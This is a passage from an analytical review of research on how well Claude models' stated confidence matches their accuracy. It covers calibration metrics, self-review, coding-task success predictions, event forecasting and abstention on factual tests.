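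The statistical explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it regresses towards the mean. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and a model gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right. If it can't tell them apart, the best it can do is give every answer 70% confidence. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is then zero, since 70% of its answers are right. But a researcher who separates the two kinds will find the model underconfident by 20 percentage points on the easy questions and overconfident by 20 on the hard ones. The effect can arise without vanity or a wish to please. A model that could partly tell the questions apart would show a smaller version of it.

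This explanation works less well for LifeEval than for most tests, because the prompt states the permitted error. The phrase "within 1 year" is all the information a model needs to lower its confidence sharply. Haiku 3's near-constant confidence therefore looks like a failure to use that information, whereas the smaller effect in the two Sonnet models could be due to imprecise knowledge of when people die.

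The pattern also appears across the study's other question sets. Each cell gives accuracy, then mean confidence.

| Question set | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles from a law school test) | 42%, 81% | 45%, 71% | 29%, 67% |
| HaluEval (judging supplied answers) | 52%, 60% | 52%, 96% | 52%, 89% |
| LifeEval | 54%, 53% | 54%, 50% | 53%, 80% |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 83%, 96% | 84%, 92% | 78%, 90% |
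| SciQ (science trivia) | 97%, 92% | 97%, 92% | 94%, 84% |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 98%, 84% | 99%, 83% | 88%, 68% |

All three models were overconfident on the logic puzzles and underconfident on the last two sets. Sonnet 3.7 got nearly all the reading comprehension questions right and one in six true-or-false questions wrong, yet it stated higher confidence in its true-or-false answers.

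The two Sonnet models' overconfidence of 39 and 26 points on the logic puzzles may not carry over to Claude with extended thinking (its long reasoning mode), because they probably ran without it. The researchers set the temperature to 0 for every model except o3, and according to Burleigh, Claude's interface requires a temperature of 1 when extended thinking is on. Without it, the Sonnet models had to solve the puzzles in the 100 words of reasoning that the prompt allowed. This may explain their surprisingly low accuracy of 42% and 45%, when DeepSeek R1, o3 and both Gemini models got over 95% right. There were also only 86 puzzles. The same temperature requirement casts some doubt on Ghosh and Panday's report that they ran Haiku 4.5 with extended thinking at a temperature of 0.

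Haiku 4.5 also showed a hard-easy effect in the Khan Academy study. On the 1,887 cases where all three experts agreed, its ECE was 0.051 and its AUROC was 0.876. On the 213 where they split two to one, its ECE rose to 0.209 and its AUROC fell to 0.620, but its mean confidence dropped only from 91% to 83%. Some of the decline in performance comes from the labels, since a two-to-one vote is a shaky standard of correctness and the third expert may be right.

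Ghosh and Panday interpret a similar pattern across models as a Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the least competent overestimate themselves most. Kimi K2 was by far the least accurate of their four models and the most overconfident. But the models' mean confidences all lay between 86% and 99.5%, while their accuracies ranged from 23% to 81%. When confidence varies so much less than accuracy, subtracting accuracy from confidence makes the least accurate model look the most overconfident. The result shows that confidence didn't track accuracy across models, but a special bias in weak models isn't needed to explain it.

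### Does longer reasoning help?

Mei and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini with low, medium and high limits on reasoning length. Averaged over the two models, the effect on calibration depended on how much the extra reasoning improved accuracy. On GPQA, going from low to high raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5 points. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only a little, and the ECE rose by more than accuracy did. This makes sense because reasoning can solve a science problem, but if the model never learned a fact, reasoning can only produce arguments for a guess.

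The researchers then looked only at questions that a model got wrong at all three reasoning lengths. From low to high, ECE on these questions rose by about 2 points for Claude and 7 for o3-mini. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals the model's mean confidence. Longer reasoning therefore made Claude slightly more confident in answers that stayed wrong. This subset leaves out every question where longer reasoning corrected the answer, so it can't show that longer reasoning makes calibration worse overall.

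Claude's stated confidence seems to be a much better guide to its accuracy after it has worked through a maths problem than before. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 give its confidence at both points. Its confidence beforehand separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.500), while its confidence afterwards had an AUROC of 0.791. The gap is far larger than the margins of error, which are about ±0.09. Across models, the benefit of waiting was modest for factual recall, where there is less to work out.

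### Does asking Claude to check its own reasoning help?

Mei and colleagues tested whether reviewing a model's reasoning reduces overconfidence. They gave the written reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model, which could not change the original answer but stated how likely it was to be right. They used three prompts. The first asked the reviewer to think about the reasoning, the second told it to identify the flaws, and the third did the same as the second but hid the original confidence.

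The stricter reviews made o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 better calibrated, most clearly on SimpleQA, but made Claude more overconfident, particularly on SimpleQA and StrategyQA. The share of Claude's answers with confidence between 90% and 95% nearly doubled, while the share at almost every level below 80% fell.

For example, on a GPQA question about the products of two chemical rearrangements, Claude chose option A with 90% confidence, but the correct answer was D. The two options agreed on the first product and differed on the second. Claude had reasoned that the second product's name should contain "hexahydro" because the starting compound's name did. All three reviews accepted that argument and gave 95% confidence, including the two with explicit instructions to look for flaws. o3-mini also answered incorrectly, with 95% confidence. Its mild review kept the confidence at 95%, but the strict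 reviews lowered it to 75% and 80%, objecting that the reasoning left out steps.

Mei and colleagues suggest only that details of Claude's closed design may be responsible. Ownership bias, the tendency of models to be more confident in answers marked as their own, is an unlikely cause, since the prompts attributed the reasoning to "the first model". A better guess is that the reviewer sees a fluent argument for one answer and none for the others. Worked solutions that led to a wrong answer similarly misled Anthropic's 2022 models in part. But o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 became less confident after reviewing the same one-sided material, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must also have reviewed it less critically.

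Sonnet 5's record as a judge of other models suggests that it may still be lenient. In the study by Choi and colleagues, it judged GPT-5.5's MMLU-Pro answers correctly 84% of the time. GPT-5.5 was right on about 80.5% of the questions, so a judge that approved every answer would have done nearly as well. This evidence is indirect, because GPT-5.5's mistakes may be hard for any model to spot, and Sonnet 5 was judging another model's answers without its reasoning.

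Longer conversations don't seem to correct overconfidence either. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 elaborated on its answers over five turns. On factual questions, it was close to calibrated at both the first and fifth turns. On technical questions, its confidence was about 95% and its accuracy about 80% by the fifth turn. On open-ended questions, its confidence was 75% to 95% and its accuracy scores were near zero throughout. Sonnet 4.6 is a capable model, so those near-zero scores probably reflect the difficulty of marking open-ended answers more than poor self-knowledge.

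### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity’s Last Exam* (2025) is a set of 2,500 questions at the limits of expert knowledge, in mathematics, the humanities and the natural sciences. It is one of the few widely used tests that measure calibration alongside accuracy. Scale Labs, which publishes a ranking of models on it, uses each model's stated confidence to compute a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error:

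$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,(\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m)^2}$$

The symbols are the same as for ECE. Squaring gives more weight to large gaps, so with the same bins the RMS error is never smaller than the ECE. In the example from the first section, where 60% of the answers had a gap of 0.15 and the rest had none, the ECE was 0.09 and the RMS error would be 0.116. RMS errors from this exam therefore can't be compared directly with the ECEs in the table above.

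As with ECE, high accuracy can hide overconfidence. The leading models did badly on both accuracy and calibration when *Humanity's Last Exam* came out, but accuracy has risen a lot since. Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 54.9%, both at maximum reasoning effort. A later Claude could therefore have a much smaller calibration error than an earlier one without being any better at telling which of its answers are wrong. Comparing the two fairly would require their mean confidence, or a measure of discrimination such as AUROC.

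### Why does Claude so often come first?

Higher accuracy partly explains Claude's lower expected calibration error (ECE). Most models state high confidence on everything, so the most accurate one tends to have the lowest ECE. On MMLU-Pro, Sonnet 5 gave valid answers to 7,561 of the 8,000 questions and got 87.3% of those right, compared with 80.5% for GPT-5.5. If the missing answers count as wrong, Sonnet 5's accuracy is still 82.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 2% more accurate than its nearest rival in the Princeton study, and Haiku 4.5 was the most accurate of the small models at scoring students' understanding.

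Mei and colleagues argue that Claude's calibration depended less on accuracy than that of the other three models. Across the five benchmarks, the correlation between accuracy and ECE was −0.69 for Claude and close to −1 for the others. But Claude's correlation is very uncertain because it is based on only five points. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.98 to +0.49, which includes the correlations of at least some of the other models.

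*ConfidenceBench* reports Brier scores, which allow a better check. The table compares each one with the baseline described earlier, the score a model would get by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Baseline | Improvement on baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 | 44% |
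| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 | −3% |

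Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score, but Gemini was right more often, while Opus 4.6's confidence was more useful. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the ECE halved and the improvement over the baseline doubled. Accuracy rose by only 1.5 points, too little to explain those changes. Sonnet 4 scored worse than the baseline on this test, so evidently not all Anthropic models are well calibrated. The one human tester did better than every model by this measure, but one person answering 200 questions is a weak basis for comparison.

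General caution, such as taking ten points off every stated confidence, would also make a model look better calibrated on hard tests and worse on easy ones. Some of Claude's results fit this, such as Sonnet 4's underconfidence on SAT-EN and SciQ and the slight bias of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 against whichever outcome they were asked about. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also led on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, where all four models scored over 90% and extra caution would have hurt it. OpenAI's o3 was more cautious than either Sonnet model on SAT-EN and SciQ, so caution isn't unique to Claude.

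Claude can lose its lead entirely when the questions and prompt change. Averaging the ECEs in Michael and colleagues' study over its six question sets gives 0.07 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, 0.10 for o3, 0.14 for Sonnet 3.7 and 0.19 for Sonnet 4. The two Claude models are the worst calibrated of the five reasoning models, and Haiku 3, at 0.25, is the worst of all eleven models. Without the logic puzzles, Sonnet 3.7 is roughly level with the best models at 0.09, but Sonnet 4 is still much worse at 0.16.

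Most of Sonnet 4's remaining error comes from HaluEval, where half of the supplied answers are deliberately false. Its mean confidence there was 95.7%, so it must have given the false answers at least 91% on average, even if it gave every true answer 100%. The prompt told the model that it had answered "to the best of your ability" and asked how confident it was in that answer. Sonnet 4 may have been so confident because it believed the answers were its own. Sonnet 3.7's mean confidence with the same prompt was 59.9%, so successive versions of Claude can respond very differently to the same wording.

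Asking for several guesses has had similarly mixed effects. It helped Claude 2 on science questions in 2023. In the Princeton study, asking for five guesses worsened Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy and calibration but lowered the calibration errors of the other three models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still came first, but by a smaller margin.

The strongest evidence for useful confidence in a current-generation small model is Burleigh's AUROC of 0.857. When Haiku handed Opus 4.6 the 7% of decisions in which its confidence was below 77%, the combination agreed with the experts almost as well as Opus alone, at 76% lower cost. But Haiku's confidence was also lower on the cases that took the experts longest to judge, so it could reflect how hard a case is for anyone rather than any knowledge of Haiku's own particular weaknesses.

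A ranking by ECE can't separate these two abilities. As with P(IK), separating them would require comparing Claude's confidence with another capable model's confidence in the same answers. Choi and colleagues already collected most of the data for this. Their judge models gave both a yes-or-no verdict on each of Sonnet 5's MMLU-Pro answers and a probability that the answer was correct, but the main analysis used only the verdicts.

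## Can Claude predict events and its own success at tasks?

Claude can estimate the probability that it will succeed at a task or that an event in the world will happen. In tests on programming tasks, Claude models usually overestimated how often they would succeed. Their forecasts of world events were only slightly better than a simple baseline.

### Predicting success before a coding task

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut ran three experiments on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Two of the experiments also included Meta's Llama models. In the first experiment, they showed each model 1,140 Python tasks from a test called BigCodeBench and asked how likely it was to solve each one in a single attempt. They told the model not to solve the task yet and warned that a later failure would have serious consequences. The model then attempted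 every task separately, which gave its true success rate. The researchers turned off extended reasoning because a model could otherwise solve the task in its hidden reasoning before estimating its chances.

Every model overestimated its success rate. Within the Claude family, overconfidence fell steadily as capability increased, and the more capable models tended to be better at distinguishing tasks they could solve from tasks they couldn't. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. Most Claude models were still worse at making this distinction than several rival models.

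### How overconfidence changes which tasks a model accepts

Suppose a model earns \$1 if it completes a task and loses an amount $L$ if it fails. With a probability $p$ of success, its expected profit is

$$p - L\,(1 - p)$$

This is positive when $p$ is above $L/(1+L)$, so the model should accept tasks with a chance of success above 50% if a failure costs \$1, and above 75% if it costs \$3. The table shows four tasks for a model that overstates its chance of success on each by 20 percentage points.

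| True chance | Stated chance | Expected profit if failure costs \$1 | Expected profit if failure costs \$3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | +\$0.60 | +\$0.20 |
| 60% | 80% | +\$0.20 | −\$0.60 |
| 40% | 60% | −\$0.20 | −\$1.40 |
| 20% | 40% | −\$0.60 | −\$2.20 |

When failure costs \$1, a calibrated model accepts the first two tasks, for an expected profit of \$0.80. The overconfident model also accepts the third, which lowers its expected profit to \$0.60. When failure costs \$3, the calibrated model accepts only the first task, for an expected profit of \$0.20. The overconfident model accepts two, for an expected loss of \$0.40.

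The second experiment by Barkan and colleagues used the \$1 version. Each model received nine coding contracts in a row. For each one, it stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned whether the code passed. This all stayed in the conversation, so the model could learn from it. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, and ran 512 different sequences.

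Most models failed to learn, but the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 were the main exceptions. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate had fallen to about half, which is the right share, and its profits rose. Its stated chance of success fell much less and stayed above 50%, and its discrimination didn't improve. Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

A model can earn more without better discrimination by applying a stricter cut-off to the same ranking of tasks. If it accepts a share $h$ of the contracts it can complete and a share $f$ of those it can't, its expected profit per contract is $0.5h - 0.5f$. With $h$ at 97% and $f$ at 87%, it earns \$0.05 per contract. A stricter cut-off might lower $h$ to 65% and $f$ to 35%, which would raise the profit to \$0.15. A perfect predictor would earn \$0.50, while a model with no discrimination would earn nothing at any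 cut-off, because $h$ and $f$ would always be equal.

Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions were close to rational given their stated chances of success. Each model accepted contracts fairly consistently when its stated chance was above some threshold. The thresholds implied risk aversion, which is why a small drop in stated confidence could cause a large drop in acceptance. This suggests that the poor decisions came from the estimates. However, the model wrote its estimate immediately before its decision, so it may have based the decision on the number it had just written.

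I'm cautious about calling this self-knowledge. The prompt told models to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence and to be more judicious, so some of the change came from following that instruction.

The tasks were also ones that all the tested models had solved or all had failed (with small adjustments for two later models), so a model could have predicted its own success just by recognising tasks that are hard for any model.

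### Confidence during a task

In the third experiment, the models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which involve fixing real issues in existing software. They could make up to 70 tool calls (commands run on a computer), and after each one they stated their chance of eventually succeeding. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their discrimination improved in the early steps and then fell below its starting level. Confidence rose quickly on the tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on the tasks they went on to fail, which gradually closed the gap between the two.

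The Sonnet models therefore lowered their confidence across contracts but raised it within a task. One likely reason is that the models saw the results of their contracts. Within a task, a model sees only its own progress, and a wrong solution can look more complete with every step.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found the opposite change in Claude Opus 4.5. They extended P(IK) from answering questions to completing tasks, using 100 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro. Opus 4.5 solved 27% of them. The same underlying model, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance of success at several points.

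| When Opus 4.5 gave its estimate | Mean estimate | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way through | 58% | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Halfway | 37% | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 17% | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| After the run, ordinary review | 61% | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| After the run, search for bugs | About 47% | 0.64 | 0.24 |

Confidence fell during 97% of the runs, but the decline did not help identify failures. Confidence fell by an average of 46 points in runs that succeeded and 38 in runs that failed. The ECE improved at the halfway point mainly because the falling estimates were passing the true success rate.

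The two studies used different models, tasks and prompts, and any of these differences could explain why confidence rose in one and fell in the other. Kaddour and colleagues told the model to look for signs of confusion in the partial work, while Barkan and colleagues asked the working model for a brief status update. The jump from 17% to 61% once a finished patch was available suggests the estimates depended heavily on how complete the work looked.

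Opus 4.5 distinguished its successes from its failures somewhat better before it began work (AUROC 0.64) than in the ordinary review afterwards (0.55), even though it had less information beforehand. That difference could be chance, since there were only 27 successes, but GPT-5.2 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro showed small differences in the same direction. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is.

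Telling the reviewer to find bugs lowered Opus 4.5's confidence by 16 points on failed patches and 8 on successful ones. The instruction may have helped the model distinguish bad patches from good ones, but the evidence for a difference is weak (p = 0.09). As described earlier, strict reviews made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more confident in its answers to test questions. The coding reviewer had an advantage because it could check a claim against the rest of the software instead of only rereading an argument. For one failed one-line patch, the reviewer estimated an 85% chance of success in an ordinary review. When told to find bugs, it noticed that another function would still leave out the new field and estimated 25%.

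### Asking for confidence without an answer

If producing an answer makes a model overconfident, asking for its confidence separately may help. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested this on Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B with multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. They showed each model ten questions and asked it to estimate, without answering them, how many it could get right. In a separate prompt, they had it answer the same questions. The table compares the ECE of this method for Claude 3 Sonnet with that of two alternatives.

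| Questions | Confidence given with each answer | Estimate after answering ten | Estimate without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school physics | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| College physics | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Expert physics | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| College biology | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Average of all nine sets | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.14 |

The averages come from Claude's rows because the paper's printed averages for Claude and GPT-4o are swapped. The 58.4% reduction in average error that the paper attributes to the method for GPT-4o is therefore the result for Claude 3 Sonnet.

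The last two columns are the most useful to compare because both methods ask for one estimate per ten questions, so the grouping can't explain the improvement. Answering first seems to have pushed Claude's estimates up to nine or ten out of ten almost regardless of the subject.

The method made calibration worse on high-school and college biology, where Claude got nearly 90% of the questions right and became underconfident. Its estimates imply a mean confidence of just over 70% on both high-school physics, where it got 44% right, and college biology, where it got 89% right. Much of the gain therefore came from Claude being more cautious in general. Users also can't tell from a single estimate for ten questions which answers to doubt.

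Confidence stated after answering can still distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones better than confidence stated beforehand, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on maths problems. This is compatible with Xu and colleagues' result because they measured calibration, not this kind of discrimination.

**Assigned personas** also changed Claude 3 Sonnet's confidence. Xu and colleagues told it to answer and estimate its score as an expert, a layperson or a randomly chosen person. It claimed more confidence as an expert and less as a layperson, but its accuracy stayed about the same, so an instruction such as "you are an expert" can raise its stated confidence without improving its answers. When playing a layperson, the model may sensibly estimate a layperson's score but then fail to stay in character when it answers. It was also underconfident when playing people of any specified race, gender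 or age, and more so as a woman than as a man.

### Confidence before and after a quiz

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with people on American football predictions, Oscar predictions, a drawing game and two quizzes. Claude models took only the quizzes. One had 22 trivia questions, and the other had 30 questions about life at an unnamed university, based on data that wasn't available online. Every question had two possible answers. Each model took each quiz 100 times, predicting its score beforehand and estimating it afterwards. The last column gives the average size of the errors in those two estimates.

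| Quiz | Participant | Correct answers | Predicted before | Estimated after | Average error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (22) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 2.2, 1.4 |
| Trivia (22) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 2.5, 2.1 |
| Trivia (22) | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 | 3.5, 3.7 |
| University (30) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 | 1.1, 1.5 |
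| University (30) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 | 4.0, 3.6 |
| University (30) | People | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 | 4.8, 4.3 |

Haiku's estimates improved after both quizzes and Sonnet's after one, while people's estimates did not improve after the trivia quiz. These results don't fit the claim in Neuroscience News' *AI Chatbots Overestimate Themselves, and Don't Realize It* that only the people seemed able to adjust their expectations afterwards. The claim fits ChatGPT and Gemini much better.

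The main rounds gave no feedback, so any improvement had to come from seeing the questions and the model's own answers. The adjustments were small. After the university quiz, Haiku's estimate was still 17.5 correct answers, but its actual score was 14.1, slightly below what guessing would give.

The Claude models' average errors in predicting their scores were smaller than people's, partly because 100 runs of one model resemble each other more than 110 people do. On trivia, people as a group predicted their average score almost exactly, but individuals were typically off by 3.5 questions. Predicting a total is also easier than knowing which answers are right. On trivia, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.65, while Haiku's was at about chance. Both models were close to chance on the university quiz (0.52 for Sonnet and 0.54 for Haiku).

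### Forecasting world events

Forecasts of events after a model's training data ended test its calibration on questions whose answers it can't have memorised. Prediction markets are a convenient source of these questions because people bet on the outcomes, so each question needs a clear resolution. The baseline is again a constant probability, here the share of events that happened. This gives the baseline a slight advantage, because nobody knows that share in advance.

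In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) introduced KalshiBench and tested five models on 300 Kalshi market questions that closed after 1 October 2025, giving them each question and the rules for settling it. Claude Opus 4.5, whose training data ended in April 2025 according to Nel, had an ECE of 0.120 and a Brier score of 0.227, compared with 0.24 for the baseline.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) used a larger set of questions from another market, Polymarket. The models were given only the question and could not look anything up. The Polymarket rows in the table cover events from 30 June 2025 onwards.

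| Claude model | Market | Forecasts | Brier score | Baseline | Improvement on baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Kalshi | 300 | 0.227 | 0.240 | 6% |
| Opus 4.1 | Polymarket | 1,502 | 0.183 | 0.216 | 15% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Polymarket | 1,502 | 0.186 | 0.216 | 14% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Polymarket | 1,152 | 0.189 | 0.217 | 13% |
| Opus 4.6 | Polymarket | 1,501 | 0.192 | 0.216 | 11% |

These improvements are small compared with the 44% that Opus 4.6 achieved on *ConfidenceBench*, but even an ideal forecaster would be uncertain about many future events.

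Opus 4.5's forecasts on KalshiBench were too extreme. It gave 20 events a probability of at least 90%, averaging 95%, but only 14 of them happened. It gave 36 events a probability below 10%, averaging 5%, and 7 of them happened, compared with the 2 or so expected from its forecasts. Across all events, its forecasts averaged 44% and 40% of the events happened, so it leaned only slightly towards "yes". OptimismBench found a small bias in the opposite direction in Opus 4.6.

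Splitting Opus 4.5's Brier score as in the first section shows that discrimination improved it by about 0.034 and miscalibration worsened it by about 0.020. The model could tell likely events from unlikely ones to some extent, but its overly extreme probabilities cancelled more than half of that advantage. These figures are rough because each group had about 30 forecasts.

Claude was the only one of Nel's five models to beat the baseline, but this may be partly because it followed the prompt, which asked for the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a figure above 50% on 299 of the 300 questions, yet its yes-or-no answers were right 65% of the time, which it could not have achieved by answering "yes" nearly every time. It was probably reporting confidence in whichever answer it had chosen. A 90% confidence in "no" would then be scored as a 90% forecast of "yes", making the model's forecasts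 look much worse than they were.

In the Polymarket study, Li and colleagues call everything from 30 June 2025 "post-cutoff", but by their own list the training data ended in July 2025 for Sonnet 4.5, August 2025 for Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Sonnet 4.6. Only Opus 4.1's ended earlier, in March 2025. The other three could have seen some outcomes in training, which should have helped them, yet Opus 4.1 had the best score. Its lead over Opus 4.6 was small but statistically significant. So newer Claude models were no better at forecasting from the question alone, although the study did not test whether they were better at finding and using current information.

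A market price is a much harder baseline to beat. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench is a continuously updated test that combines questions from prediction markets with questions generated from databases. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems had probably caught up with people with exceptional forecasting records. But the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Some of the leading systems combine commercial models with specialised forecasting software, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* puts unaided models such as GPT and Claude further behind.

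On the market questions, the systems receive the current price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that by 11 August 2026, 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had scored worse than that price, and none had reliably beaten it. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, gave spring 2026 Brier scores on market questions of about 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI. Those scores aren't comparable with Claude's 0.18 to 0.23, because Claude had no price to start from. When a question has an active market, the price is probably a better forecast than Claude's unaided estimate.

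## Does Claude say "I don't know" when it should?

Declining a question is the same kind of decision as declining a coding contract, and the same threshold applies. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $c$ points and "I don't know" earns nothing, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above $c/(1+c)$. That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. When $c$ is zero, as on most tests, guessing never loses points.

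The table shows this for a perfectly calibrated model given 100 questions. The model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 40 questions, 60% on each of another 30, and 20% on each of the last 30.

| Penalty | Questions it should answer | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score | Score if it answers everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | The 70 with a chance of 60% or more | 54 | 16 | 30 | 38 | 20 |
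| 3 | The 40 with a chance of 90% | 36 | 4 | 60 | 24 | −60 |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row, but the right number of abstentions rises from 0 to 60. An abstention rate alone therefore shows very little. A high rate can reflect caution, as in the bottom row, or gaps in knowledge.

Reading the abstention rate together with the shares of right and wrong answers helps, but it can't always distinguish a cautious model from an ignorant one. A model with a 90% chance of being right on 40 questions and no idea about the other 60 would also get 36 right and 4 wrong, and abstain on 60. The cautious model would have got 24 of its 60 declined questions right and the ignorant one none, but a researcher can only find that out by making both models answer them.

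### How the tests score abstention

Three tests bear most directly on Claude. All are closed-book, so the model can't search the web.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test from the company Artificial Analysis with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the sciences. An automated system writes the questions from authoritative sources and keeps the difficult ones. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident and says that abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

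The headline score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. This sets $c$ at 1, which makes 50% the right threshold. Partially correct answers and abstentions count as zero. When the test came out in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, which is the score a model would get by abstaining on every question.

The second test, Google's *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), cuts OpenAI's SimpleQA from 4,326 questions to 1,000 by removing duplicates and wrong or disputed answers. The questions are obscure, such as the birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim. A grading model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A hedged reply is still marked correct or incorrect if it commits to one answer. Replies that list several candidates without choosing one, or that give a vague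 figure such as "around 100k", count as not attempted, so the abstention share includes some replies that never admit ignorance.

SimpleQA Verified has no explicit penalty for errors. Its main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one over all questions and one over attempted questions. If a model attempts a share $A$ of the questions and gets a share $R$ of all questions right, this simplifies to

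$$F_1 = \frac{2R}{1 + A}$$

Answering one more question raises a model's F1 if the answer's chance of being right is above $R/(1+A)$, which is half the model's current F1. A model with an F1 of 28% gains by answering any question it has a better than 14% chance of getting right. F1 discourages wild guesses, but the Omniscience Index discourages guessing far more.

The third test, 100Q-Hard, is Anthropic's own. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's published evaluations, it consists of difficult factual questions written by people. Graders sort the replies into correct, incorrect and uncertain, and the main score is again correct answers minus incorrect ones.

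### Claude 4: cautious, but also less knowledgeable

On SimpleQA Verified, the two Claude 4 models declined about two thirds of the questions, while most of the other models answered nearly all. The last two columns of the table show the published results with penalties of 1 and 3 applied, respectively.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | F1 | Score with $c = 1$ | Score with $c = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
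| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 55.6 | +11.7 | −75.5 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 52.3 | +7.2 | −80.2 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 62.6% | 3.0% | 34.9 | −28.2 | −153.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 28.3 | +2.9 | −29.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 59.6% | 24.6 | −5.8 | −52.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.5% | 21.4% | 66.1% | 18.7 | −8.9 | −51.7 |

Opus 4's rank depends on how much an error costs. Among the 13 models that Haas and colleagues tested, it comes seventh on F1, fourth with a penalty of 1, and first with a penalty of 3. Even then it scores below zero, so a user who loses three times as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one would have done better to ask none of these models. (The models didn't know about these penalties, and might have abstained more if they had.)

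Caution explains only part of the gap in correct answers. To match GPT-5's 50.9%, Opus 4 would have had to get 49% of its declined questions right. Declining them all would have been a very poor policy if it had known about half the answers, so it probably knew fewer of these facts than GPT-5.

Sonnet 4 abstained slightly more than Opus 4 but did worse. Only 37% of its attempted answers were right, compared with 54% for Opus 4. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, Sonnet 4 lost points on average when it answered, so it answered too many questions even though it declined two thirds of them.

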